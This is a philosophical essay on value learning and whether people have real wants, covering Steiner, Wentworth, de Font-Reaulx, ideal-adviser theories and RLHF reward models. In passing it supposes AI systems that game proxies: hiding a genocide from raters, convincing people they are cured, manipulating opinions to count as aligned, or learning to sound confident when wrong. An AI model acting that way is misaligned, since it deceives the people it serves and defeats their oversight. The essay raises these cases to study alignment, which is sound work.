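- **Advancing understanding of human cognition.** Neuroscientists and psychologists often want an intuitive causal story about how the mind works. Computing cost matters least here, and even a description too vague to run on a computer can be useful.

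No model will be best for all four uses. Steiner places most work on value learning under the third use, since researchers usually want a model that contains an identifiable "human values" object. He once assumed they could get this through the first use, because the right kind of model would learn human values as it was trained to predict people accurately. He came to doubt that such a model exists, because any model flexible enough to learn human values is also flexible enough to predict people in some quite different way.

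*How to get value learning and reference wrong* (Steiner, 2019) describes several months of abandoned drafts. In one of them, Steiner tried to set out how people actually hold preferences, through associations, rules of thumb and verbal reasoning about the future. The resulting models were so fine-grained that none of their basic parts could serve as the person's values. He also found that what people judge to be good varies with context, as does what they count as a heap. He remarks that we tend to think goodness has an essence, though nobody feels the need to distil the essence of heaps for a computer.

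Models with clearly marked values have the opposite fault. The simplest is *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks. If researchers fit this model to people who buy lottery tickets, they have to conclude that those people value the tickets in themselves. The model also implies that people who aren't taking the best available steps to ensure humanity's survival don't care much about it. Researchers can allow for laziness, bias and poor foresight, but each allowance lets more sets of values fit the same behaviour.

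### The artificial intentional stance

Steiner wants an *artificial intentional stance*, a way for an AI system to get from raw sensory data to reasoning about people who want things, roughly as people do. He contrasts this with the system's "native ontology", the picture of the world that gives the system its best predictions. Rewarding accuracy produces the native ontology, so if the two pictures differ, as he expects, more training for accuracy will favour the native ontology over the intentional stance.

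A better idea is to reward accuracy while limiting computation. People presumably use the intentional stance because it takes little computation, and Dennett's Martian had to do an enormous amount without it. But Steiner doubts that this limit leads to only one answer. The psychological models that people use have changed over history, so models can vary at least that much even among creatures with the same kind of brain. A machine has different senses and a different memory. With access to Ruth's calendar and card payments, it might predict her lunches with the least computation by tracking some blend of meeting length and hours since breakfast. That quantity has no name in any human language, and nobody would call it something Ruth wants.

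Engineers can add other pressures during training, such as regularisation, which penalises a neural network for certain kinds of complexity and often helps it handle new cases. Steiner thought this worth trying, in case the intentional stance is in some sense the obvious way to model people, but he didn't expect the standard penalties to be enough. A penalty that favoured human ways of thinking about humans would be so complicated that engineers might need machine learning to produce it, and they would then have to explain how the second system had learned the right thing.

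A system can also be too good at prediction to learn the concept people intend. Suppose people try to teach an AI what strawberries are by giving it examples. The hypothesis that fits best is "whatever these people would give as an example", which includes any plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool them. Steiner gives the example of teaching an ancient Roman, who could learn to pick out horses from some gestures and broken Latin but would need many lessons to understand potassium-40, even though a horse is physically far more complicated. The Roman's brain already has a short label for horses. An AI system would need similarly short labels for whatever is obvious to humans, and knowing the laws of physics wouldn't give it those labels.

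Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an established proposal, tries to get round this by treating teaching as a joint activity. The system assumes that another player knows the goal and is trying to help it learn, so it can learn from people's choice to offer real strawberries and leave out the plastic ones. But strictly speaking, the whole universe produces the system's data. A system that can model more of the universe than a single person might settle on the wrong part of it as its partner, such as Ruth together with the advertising she saw that morning. Telling the system that its partner is Ruth requires a way to pick her out from the rest of the world, which is the ability the method was meant to provide.

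Steiner concludes that the stance must come from information people provide about people. Language is an obvious source. He considered training one system on both text and sensory data, so that it would learn the human level of description from words like "want". In his post-mortem, he judged that this might handle the everyday work of turning "Charlie wants to go to the gym" into sensible actions, but he doubted that it would model people the way they want to be modelled. He also warned that a system can hold a decent conversation without taking the intentional stance.

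Steiner was writing when GPT-2 was a recent language model. Later models have trained on far more text, much of it written by people explaining one another in terms of what they want. These models learn to predict descriptions of people as well as their behaviour, so his doubts about pure prediction don't fully apply to them. But they would still have to use what they had learned about wants when making plans. Steiner insists on this because a model of people doesn't help those people unless it affects what the system does.

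### From wants to strawberries and gyms

Steiner calls the intentional stance "infectious" because treating a person as an agent with desires also requires modeling what they want in human terms. If you want to eat a strawberry, you want a strawberry as people think of it, as something one can buy, pick or eat, rather than a particular arrangement of molecules. "Eat" is a human-level notion too. Steiner therefore says it would fail to have the AI model the world as accurately as possible and have programmers add a rule that one object in it, the user, is an agent with desires.

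Charlie Steiner, in *The AI is the model*, makes the same point about wanting to go to the gym. No state of the AI's native ontology is the thing he wants, so the system needs abstractions for "go" and "gym" that fit with its abstraction for "Charlie". He borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *umwelt*, which means the world as an organism models it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and warm mammals, which it detects by smell and temperature. To understand what somebody wants, an AI system has to model that person's umwelt as well as the person.

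This is a problem for an approach Soares considered, in which one marks off the part of an AI's world model that represents the operator and extracts the operator's preferences from it. Those preferences would refer to things outside the marked part, such as gyms and strawberries. In principle the system could translate them into scores for complete histories of the world, but *The AI is the model* argues that the result would be too large to construct or use in practice. A planner would instead have to keep consulting the human-level model, and one could no longer separate values from planning. Steiner once hoped to find a compact object that one could plug into an AI, but he came to think that the whole system would have to play that role.

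John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, reached a similar difficulty from a very different starting point. He supposes that a person is an ideal reasoner with a definite utility function, a numerical score for how well things are going. Even this person's values would mostly concern latent variables, which she infers and doesn't directly observe. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, all of which they infer from data such as the light that reaches their eyes, and they care about the actual state of these things. If an AI asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they may overlook a genocide that the pictures don't show. The AI might then learn that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news.

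So the AI should aim at the actual things a person values, but the person may be wrong about what exists. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts her model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it uses its own, her values may not refer to anything in it.

Abram Demski gives a more familiar example in a 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*. We talk about depression as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. People who can't grasp the detailed version might still want to be rid of depression, and an AI's model might contain all the details but no single variable for depression. The AI shouldn't merely convince them that they are cured, and it would help them less well if it adopted their cruder model. Wentworth suggests finding the most faithful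 translation between the two models, but Demski points out that there may be no good one. He proposes that the system use models that, in people's own judgment, track what they care about. Most of us already defer in this way to a psychiatrist who we believe understands depression better than we do.

The pointers problem supports Steiner's claim that abstraction spreads, but not his claim that wants are relative to a model, because the problem arises even though Wentworth's ideal reasoner has exactly one utility function. Wentworth's discussion also suggests a limit to Steiner's view. An alien with a radically different picture of the world could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern, and that examining one tells you about others. If wants were like trees in this way, they would depend less on the choice of model. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, a reply whose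 author says they are not confident, argues that some abstractions are more natural than others because most of the learning algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently favour them. That is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have a concept of trees. It's less clear that it would have our concept of wanting, since the same human can be usefully modelled in so many ways.

### Competent preferences

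If there are no true values to find, Steiner needs another way to judge some attributions better than others. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts, he calls a preference *competent* if modelling a person as an agent with that preference is very useful for predicting them across many contexts. He compares such preferences to the ideal gas law, which describes a useful regularity but is neither fundamental nor universal. A competent preference can be narrow, so one can say that somebody prefers two bananas to one without explaining the rest of their behaviour.

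He suggests measuring a model's competence by the bits of prediction it gains, over some period, minus the bits needed to describe it:

$$\text{competence}=\text{bits of prediction gained}-\text{bits of model complexity}.$$

Suppose Ruth gets 100 offers of either one banana or two, and takes two on 95 of them. A model that treats each choice as a coin flip needs one bit per choice, or 100 bits, to record what she did. A model that gives her a 95% chance of taking two needs only

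$$-95\log_2 0.95-5\log_2 0.05\approx 7.0+21.6=28.6\ \text{bits}.$$

The model "Ruth prefers two bananas to one, and acts on it 95% of the time" therefore gains about 71.4 bits. If it takes 20 bits to describe, its competence is about 51 bits.

Suppose Ruth takes two bananas on only 55 out of 100 occasions, depending on how people ask and which arguments she has just read. A 55% model gains less than one bit but still takes about 20 bits to describe, so its competence is around minus 19. Ruth may sincerely say she prefers two, but by this measure the preference is incompetent. Competence also depends on the length of the observation period. At a rate of 95%, the gain exceeds the length of a 20-bit description only after 29 offers.

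A reader asked Steiner what it would mean to violate a competent preference. He answered that the preference goes unsatisfied, but raised a possible loophole. If Ruth wants two bananas but an AI only ever gives her one, then "she prefers two, except when the AI gives her one" might seem to predict her life better, and under that description the AI could never count as violating her preferences. He replied that competence depends on how well a model predicts, not on how often people get what they want. Even if Ruth received single bananas all her life, the hypothesis that she wants two could still best explain her reactions to them.

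The measure works well when nearly all reasonable models give the same result. Steiner's example is trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash the dolphins brought them from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard the trash and tear it into smaller pieces. We predict the trainers much better by supposing that they wanted a clean pool than one full of scraps. Steiner calls this a one-sided competent preference, and an AI system could usefully check its plans against such preferences. The check is less helpful if the system produces things that people can't evaluate, because people will have no competent preference against those things.

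Steiner acknowledges that competence is different from importance. People can be more consistent about trifles than about what matters most to them. He adds that a preference can be only so important if it is almost useless for predicting someone. Wentworth's ideal reasoner makes that claim somewhat harder to defend. She cares whether strangers are happy even when none of her choices could affect them, so this concern doesn't change what she chooses. It might affect what she says, but then much depends on how much weight the model gives to speech.

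### What makes a model agent-shaped

A more basic gap in the banana calculation is that it never uses the word "prefers". The rule "Ruth's hand goes to the larger bunch 95% of the time" describes a habit rather than a want, but it makes the same predictions. If it also takes 20 bits to describe, it gets the same score of 51, and if it takes 15 bits, it scores better.

More varied evidence can distinguish a preference from a habit. Suppose the 100 offers come in five kinds, 20 of each: the bananas are within reach, or Ruth has to cross the room, fill in a form, make a trade or send a colleague. She still gets two bananas 19 times out of 20 for each kind. If each kind needs its own 15-bit habit, the five habits take 75 bits and gain 71.4, for a score of about minus 4. The single preference still scores 51. This is a numerical version of Bennett's unity condition, and it fits Steiner's emphasis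 on a wide range of contexts.

However, the preference gets that score only if the model already includes a planner that links Ruth's wanting bananas to her crossing rooms and filling in forms. Describing a planner might take hundreds of bits, far more than the banana preference alone could save. The planner becomes worth including when it also links her wants for curry, sleep and promotion to what she does. Even then, a model without wants could score better across all her behaviour, particularly if many of its parts together filled the role that wants would otherwise play.

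A high score can't show that a model attributes wants, so Steiner considers only agent-shaped models and takes a person's preferences from the best of them. But he doesn't define "agent-shaped". Requiring only the usual parts of an agent, for beliefs, wants and choice, would let in too much. The thermostat that "wants" to raise its output signal would qualify, and so might a particle simulation with a high score attached to whatever movement comes next. Requiring perfect rationality would exclude everyone. Steiner wants the models to have some human limitations, and he relies on common sense about which actions are open to a person, so that people with cancer don't count as preferring it merely because some physically possible sequence of movements would cure it.

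A serious objection is that everything now depends on the term "agent-shaped", which has no definition. Steiner acknowledges this. He calls the definition of agent-shaped models "somewhat magical", meaning that it ought to be possible but he doesn't know how to do it. *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, lists as unsolved the problem of how to bias an AI's world model towards agent-shaped models of humans, or how to find such models inside a larger one. When a reader asked whether he had formalised his approach, Steiner said he hadn't bothered, because any formula would still contain terms that hid the hard problems, including a measure of how agent-shaped a model is. He would like people's meta-preferences, their preferences about how others model them, to help settle the matter. But a system needs some model of people before it can infer those preferences, so its designers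 would still have to choose the initial model.

The lack of a definition of agent-shaped models is a bigger problem for Steiner's plan to build a value learner than for his claim that wants are relative to a model. Nobody can program a system to look for such models without defining them. But if two research teams used different definitions and inferred different wants from the same record of Ruth's behaviour, Steiner could say that neither team had missed a fact about her. Someone who believes that wants exist independently of any model would have to say that at least one team had.

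## The case that there are facts about what a person really wants

If one research team concludes that Ruth cares more about curry than about saving twenty minutes, and another concludes the opposite, realists about wants hold that at most one team is right, even if nobody ever finds out which.

Most people assume there are facts about what they really want. Steiner admits in *Goodhart: Endgame* that the assumption of a unique fact about what we feel and want at a given time is so convenient that we can hardly avoid it. He doesn't think its convenience makes it true, so realists about desires need other arguments.

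### No fact about wants, no alignment problem

In an online discussion, Steiner asked whether his goal was to survive. He drives, which is risky, and he deliberately does things like moving to a new city and making new friends, which in some sense make him a different person. If he really wants to survive, driving is a mistake he makes because it is common in his culture and he has a poor feel for statistics. On another reading, he judges the risks more rationally, and his goal is more complicated than survival.

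Another participant answered that there seems to be a fact about what Steiner wants overall, even if it is hard to predict. Without one, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with him, and so no alignment problem.

One can turn this into an argument for realism. Suppose being aligned with someone means acting on what they want overall. An AI that poisoned its user would plainly be misaligned, so there must be a fact about what the user wants. The argument is awkward for Steiner, who works on the alignment problem and needs to be able to call some AI systems misaligned.

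His answer begins with Goodhart's law. When someone tries hard to raise a measure that tracks what they want, the measure tends to stop tracking it. If a 100-question test is a good guide to how much students know, and schools change whatever will raise the scores, they will end up teaching those 100 answers and little else. In value learning, people usually apply the law by comparing what an AI has learned with the user's true values. Even a small gap between them looks dangerous, because a powerful AI may steer the world to wherever the gap is widest.

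Steiner calls this picture "Absolute Goodhart". In his replacement, "Relative Goodhart", we can compare inferred values only with other inferred values. An AI then behaves badly if it models people in a way they object to, settles disagreements between models of them in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner wants the AI to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us" rather than hit one tiny target.

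This is a good reply to the argument. Suppose three reasonable models of Ruth disagree about how much she minds queues but agree that she doesn't want to be poisoned. An assistant that poisons her is misaligned on all three. An assistant that orders her curry on a busy day may be aligned on one model and not on another, and there may be no further fact about whether it is aligned. Many ordinary words, such as "tall", work the same way. There is no exact height at which a man becomes tall, but a man of two metres is tall by any reasonable standard.

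A realist can still ask what makes a model reasonable, since something has to rule out the model on which Ruth wants poison. If facts about Ruth rule it out, then there are facts about what she wants, although perhaps fewer than the realist hoped for. If people's opinions about models rule it out, an AI might make itself aligned by changing those opinions. Steiner does judge models partly by people's meta-preferences, and he accepts that this is self-referential. The argument seems to show that there are some facts about what people want. It doesn't show that those facts determine a single answer to every question, but the alignment problem doesn't require that.

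Steiner also imagined a realist asking whether an AI could find the model of himself that Steiner relies on when he calls an AI design bad, and use it to locate his wants. The realist also asked whether that model's special role would make those wants the real ones. Steiner answered that an AI could do something like this, but the result wouldn't be unique, because he uses several models of himself and all of them are vague and fallible. The realist then pointed out that Steiner must eventually act on one of them. Steiner replied that calling whatever he ends up doing "what I wanted" doesn't help someone who is still deciding.

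### Hard to infer or not there at all

In the introduction to *Reducing Goodhart* (2021), Steiner argues that people have no true values for an AI to match. Anyone inferring a person's preferences has to decide what state the environment is in, which physical system to draw the preferences from, how to draw them, how to resolve inconsistencies, and how to extend the results to new situations. Different choices can lead to very different preferences, and Steiner thinks there is no privileged way to choose.

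A commenter objected that all this shows only that inference is difficult. Ruth's canteen served a definite number of lunches in its first year, even if nobody ever knows what it was and different ways of estimating it give different answers.

The commenter treated wants as the adjustable settings of a model that represents a person as an agent. No settings will make the model predict a real person perfectly, because people aren't exactly like it. The commenter found this uncontroversial but boring. They thought it would be much more interesting if no settings came close to predicting people well enough, but nothing on Steiner's list implied that.

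Steiner answered that he was mostly arguing against a naive picture, in which people have a utility function and we can judge how well an AI is doing by comparing its results with that function. For him, the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without such a unique standard. The commenter found this confusing, because Steiner seemed to be claiming that the picture was wrong while arguing that it was too hard to use. Steiner agreed that he needed to make his claim clearer.

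Steiner gives a better answer in the last post of the series. If somebody knew the exact state of his brain and could still draw different conclusions about what he wants, the problem wouldn't be a lack of evidence. Wants would then differ from the number of lunches the canteen served, which a complete physical history of the canteen would settle. Steiner adds that rival accounts of a person can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, and that we don't have to treat them as hypotheses, each with some probability of being the true one. He challenges anyone looking for true values to spell out how their favourite procedure models people, explain why that way is good, and compare it with some reasonable alternatives.

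This correctly identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because realists and Steiner disagree about whether complete knowledge of a brain would leave room for different inferences. The commenter's objection is also limited. It leaves open that some setting of the model fits a person well, but several settings might fit about equally well, as Dennett thought could happen with Brown's and Jones's accounts of Ella, and realists need one of them to be correct.

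Another reader offered a way to accept Steiner's story about Doritos and remain a realist. The reader prefers apples in the ancestral environment and Doritos in the modern one, and in some future one might prefer simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss. The reader saw no problem with this as long as people have coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to live in. An AI can check which environment someone is in before choosing their food. There might be conflicts, for example if the modern person wants to move to the future environment and the ancestral one finds the idea frightening. But the reader thought this was no worse than preferring oranges when holding an apple and apples when holding an orange.

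Steiner replied that people don't have coherent preferences even within one environment. If someone offers him Doritos or an apple and he says "apple", they use his answer to update their model of him rather than reading a number from inside his head. The reader's scheme builds a person's overall preferences out of smaller, more local ones, so at some point it has to infer preferences directly from facts about the person. Unless people behave like rational maximisers at that level, all the original problems remain.

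The reader seems to be right that a change of behaviour between environments isn't enough to refute realism, since someone who wants porridge at breakfast and curry at lunch can still have definite wants. Steiner has to rely on his other claim, that the facts don't determine what someone wants even in a single environment.

### Brains, evolution and introspection

One commenter on Steiner's 2019 post thought that the thermostat comparison left out the most important fact about us: people can introspect on their own desires, so there is a part of them that "actually wants" something. The commenter quoted an earlier discussion about a simple robot, in which somebody had pointed out that the robot doesn't care what it actually wants. Humans do care, because they have additional structure. Wei Dai, another participant in that discussion, had concluded that our actual values come from our being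 philosophers, not consequentialists, meaning that they come from our ability to reflect on our goals and not from our tendency to steer towards outcomes. The commenter concluded that a good model of our desires must also model our introspection, and thought this made the problem much harder.

The participant who defended realism in the discussion about driving also wanted to use evidence beyond behaviour. We can learn a lot about what people probably want from human evolution, and we could learn how intelligent someone is from information about their brain. Such evidence can rule out some strange interpretations. Suppose Ruth always loses at chess. Her moves might fit someone who wants to win but plays badly, or a brilliant player who wants to lose. If we learned that she can think only two moves ahead, we could rule out the second interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns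 what one can infer from behaviour alone, so it doesn't show that we couldn't determine what she wants from all the evidence together.

Steiner accepts that evolution is informative, but only once we know what evolved creatures tend to want, and to know that we must already have interpreted some of them. We can then check how well our interpretation of one case fits with the others. The history of natural selection alone doesn't determine what a creature wants. Our ancestors' taste for sugar helped them leave descendants, but it doesn't follow that someone eating a biscuit wants descendants, and the use of contraception suggests that some people don't.

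Steiner has similar doubts about introspection, which is much better at producing talk about what we want than at producing a score for every state of the universe. He also thinks no separate part of us does the introspecting. Dividing the mind into parts uses yet another model, and we could have divided it differently. The commenter answered that what people say about hypothetical choices is about as far from such a score as their actual choices are, so learning from what they say shouldn't be much harder than learning from what they do. Steiner hoped this was true, but he thought that learning from speech would require modelling speech and other behaviour together, with some extra parts that he didn't yet understand.

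The need to interpret evidence isn't a strong objection to realism. To read a mercury thermometer, you need to know how mercury expands, but there is still a fact about how hot the room is. If brain scans, evolutionary history and self-reports all led to the same account of Ruth's wants, however people interpreted them, realists would have good reason to think the account was true. Steiner needs the stronger claim that reasonable interpretations would keep conflicting.

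If Ruth says she takes the soup because her doctor told her not to stand for long, we learn something we couldn't have learned from the record of her lunches. Her testimony is less useful if she makes up her reasons afterwards.

The commenter who argued that full models of people must include agency suggested looking in the brain for a fact about what a person really wants. If people use several models of what they want, the brain presumably has some procedure for weighing them against each other. That procedure may not do anything important, in which case an algorithm could replace it. But if it does, the top priority for value learning might be to find out what it does and "form moral opinions about it".

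That last step matters because Ruth might not accept the result as what she really wanted if the procedure gave a lot of weight to her tiredness or to a poster she had walked past. A neuroscientist could still trace the procedure to explain how her brain settled on soup. The commenter agreed with Steiner that nobody can read wants directly off a person's physical state, at least without much more psychology and philosophy.

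### Inferring wants from other wants

A person's wants also depend on one another, which could help narrow down the interpretations. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that an AI could use these connections to infer wants that nobody has acted on. He calls wants "values", but says that readers may substitute "desires" or "preferences". He takes values to be psychological facts. On his account, a person values an outcome to a certain degree if they are disposed to judge it valuable to that degree were they to encounter it, so people can value things they have never thought about.

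An AI that learns only from behaviour will miss many of the things a person wants. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to run away from one. Statistics can sometimes fill the gap, as when Spotify uses someone's listening history and other people's to predict whether they will like a band they have never heard. But a new kind of catastrophe has no precedents, and a more capable AI needs to judge more unprecedented outcomes.

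People seem to work out what others want quite easily. De Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is highly confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health.

His main example is Miriam, who doesn't want to get the flu and believes that a vaccine will help. We can infer that she values being vaccinated and will probably get the shot. We can also reason in the other direction. If we see her getting a flu shot, we can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu.

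His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ has two parts:

$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i).$$

Here $r(o)$ is how much the person values $o$ for its own sake. The impact terms measure how much better or worse $o$ makes her prospects for other outcomes $x_i$, according to her own beliefs. For one such outcome,

$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]-\big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big].$$

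Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She thinks she has a 4% chance of catching it with the vaccine and a 10% chance without. The impact of being vaccinated is then $-4-(-10)=6$. If she slightly dislikes having been injected, so that $r$ is −2, being vaccinated is worth 4 to her overall. If she believed she was already immune, the vaccine would make no difference to her chances, and only the −2 would remain. (In the full version, de Font-Reaulx replaces the conditional probabilities with probabilities of what would happen if $o$ came about. Otherwise Miriam would have to value carrying a vaccination card, since people who carry one get less flu.)

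Standard inverse reinforcement learning can miss this structure. From Miriam's choice of the vaccine, it may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she doesn't want the flu, and no basis for offering her a pill that worked better.

De Font-Reaulx builds on Bayesian theory of mind, a family of models that consider many combinations of beliefs and values and give more weight to those that best explain what a person does. When Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the model has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it will rate the second explanation as more likely. De Font-Reaulx wants such models to explain a person's values by their other values in the same way.

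The method assumes that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value a means to the extent that they expect it to promote what they value more basically. It doesn't assume that their beliefs are true. De Font-Reaulx thinks neuroscience overwhelmingly supports the assumption of instrumental rationality, because many studies find that computations of expected value best explain motivation and many other mental functions.

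Even if that is true in general, people's values may not fit together as well as the formula requires. Stich's chocolate lover knows that one taste will give him a week of hives, and he wants it anyway. We can fit this to the formula by giving the chocolate an enormous $r$, so that the pleasure outweighs the hives. But if we can always raise $r$ when somebody seems irrational, we learn little by assuming that people are rational. If we can't, the formula will be wrong about what some people want.

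This structure may cover only part of a person's values. De Font-Reaulx rejects the common view that human values are irreducibly complex, but his own list of things people value includes fast cars, freedom of speech and Liverpool scoring. If you know that somebody supports Liverpool, you can infer many of their other wants, such as a ticket to the match. It's much harder to infer that they support Liverpool from their desire to be healthy and avoid pain. The method explains how means depend on ends, but there could still be a very large number of ends.

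The argument helps realists because it makes a single want harder to reinterpret in isolation. Someone who claims that Miriam secretly wants the flu has to explain why she got the vaccine, avoids coughing colleagues and complains when she is ill. Dennett made a similar point about the thermostat with eyes and a fuel budget. But de Font-Reaulx assumes that values are psychological facts and argues that an AI could learn them. Steiner could use the same method and say that it produces a very good model of Miriam as an agent.

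### What a person would want if they knew more

People often want things only because they are wrong about something. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of someone who values smoking because they falsely believe that it has negligible effects on their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke.

Suppose, in his formula, that smoking gives this person 5 points of pleasure and that they value serious illness at −100. They think smoking raises their chance of serious illness by one percentage point, so they value smoking at $5-1=4$. If it actually raises the chance by thirty percentage points, then with the same tastes and accurate beliefs they would value it at $5-30=-25$. Given the model, both numbers are facts about the smoker, and a realist has to say which one represents what the smoker really wants.

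Many realists would choose the second. Bernard Williams defended something close to this in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979). In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought it would be very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. He held that what someone has reason to do depends on what they could arrive at by deliberating soundly from their existing motivations, without relying on false beliefs.

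Peter Railton goes further in "Moral Realism" (1986). He describes Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse, and that clear fluids would help. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full information about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons about it perfectly. Railton argues that Lonnie's interest lies in what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want, which is clear fluids.

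Philosophers call these views ideal-adviser theories. The ideal self advises the actual person rather than choosing for itself, because its needs would differ from theirs. For example, a fully informed Ruth would want the actual Ruth to read a menu, even though she wouldn't need to read one herself.

This gives realists a good account of mistakes. On Steiner's view, driving without a seatbelt is a mistake relative to a description of people as wanting to live. On Railton's view, a person can be mistaken even if nobody has described them correctly, because the facts about their body and circumstances determine what a better-informed version of them would advise. Railton also thinks these facts help explain what people do. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may come to want them next time without understanding why they worked.

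Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to AI in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004). In one of his examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without giving him what he wanted. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should do so only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

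Yudkowsky didn't assume that extrapolation would always give a clear answer. He used the word "spread" for cases where what someone would want is unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where their wishes conflict. For example, a person's volition about bananas is muddled if they wouldn't want a banana if they got one tomorrow, but would complain if they didn't get one. He also distinguished wishes that a person would readily accept after a short explanation from wishes that would baffle their present self.

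The main difficulty for all these theories is that there are many ways to improve a person. Correcting Fred's belief about the boxes is easy, but whether Ruth would become a vegetarian after reading every argument about eating meat might depend on the order in which she read them. In experiments, even the wording of a question can change people's preferences. Williams himself thought there was no fixed boundary between rational deliberation and things like inspiration or conversion. David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) raises a related problem. To compare lives fairly, the ideal adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But for an Amish person who knows nothing of other ways of life, that ignorance is part of what life is like, and the adviser, who knows about all of them, does not share it.

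A realist could improve people's wishes in the way those people want. Yudkowsky took this approach, proposing that the AI extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish. This is close to Steiner's use of meta-preferences.

Steiner is still sceptical of the proposal. When a reader of *Reducing Goodhart* asked how coherent extrapolated volition related to the true values whose existence he denied, he answered that extrapolated volition isn't a utility function and is "mostly poetry". Yudkowsky had said his own definition was "in poetic terms". Steiner said that people have values in the ordinary sense, but no single utility function from which every deviation is bad. The reader had suggested that if coherent extrapolated volition turned out not to be what humans want, we could optimise for it anyway. That may be a sensible policy, but it makes extrapolated volition a target that people choose,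 whereas a realist wants it to be one that they discover.

Realists could retreat to the view that a person really wants something only if every reasonable way of informing them leads to the same answer. The smoker would probably pass this test, while Ruth's opinion of meat might not. This view is much closer to Steiner's position than realism seemed at first, but it is still a claim about the person, not about our models. Suppose someone smoked in 1900, when neither they nor anyone around them knew how dangerous it was. A model from that time might have represented them as content to smoke and predicted their behaviour very well. If they would have wanted to stop on learning the truth, however they learned it, the realist can say that this was already a fact about them.

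## The case for learning values without modelling desires

Developers already train AI systems to behave in ways people approve of without deciding whether there are facts about what anyone really wants. They ask people which of two outputs is better, have the system copy human judgement, or hold it to the standards of a role such as "assistant". None of these methods requires an explicit account of anyone's desires, but all rely on some assumption about what people are trying to do.

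### Learning from comparisons

Almost anyone can watch two clips of a simulated robot and pick the one that looks more like a backflip, even though it is hard to write a rule that scores backflips and few people could demonstrate one by working the robot's joints. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a training method around such comparisons, using clips one or two seconds long. One neural network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the behaviour people preferred, while another learned to act in ways that earned high scores. People then compared clips of the new behaviour, and the process repeated. The robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, and nobody had to define a backflip or explain their choices.

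Developers now use the same approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train language models. Raters compare two responses to a prompt, and the reward model learns to predict which one they will choose. The usual formula comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}},$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two responses. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a medical question and 75 choose A. The odds of choosing A are then 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, so the best-fitting gap between the scores is $\ln 3\approx 1.10$.

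The gap is 1.10 whatever led the raters to choose A. They may have wanted the information it contained, or A's confident tone may have misled them when A was wrong and B was right. The reward model learns the same thing in both cases, so a system trained to raise its score may learn to sound confident.

There is evidence that tone misleads raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, then compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, which alone doesn't show that tone raises ratings, since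 better answers may also sound more assertive. The error reports are harder to explain this way. Language models have changed a lot since 2023, and better-trained raters might make fewer of these mistakes, but the formula still couldn't detect the ones they made.

### The chooser inside the formula

The comparison formula is the Boltzmann-rational planner from Ruth's lunches, written in another form:

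$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}.$$

A reward model trained on comparisons already has a planner, in the form of an assumption that the rater usually picks the option with the higher score and makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the scores grows.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this chooser. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) describes fitting the formula as modelling "the human's internal reward function". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula an approximation of human preferences that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously treats the reward model as a proxy for a complex feedback process. It recommends testing whether the model predicts new comparisons, and advises against reading its raw scores as absolute measures of utility. Christiano and colleagues note that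 the formula works like Elo ratings in chess. A statistician can fit it to raters' choices without assuming anything about their minds. Staying neutral is harder once developers train a system to maximise the score, because they then need some reason to think that a higher score is better for somebody.

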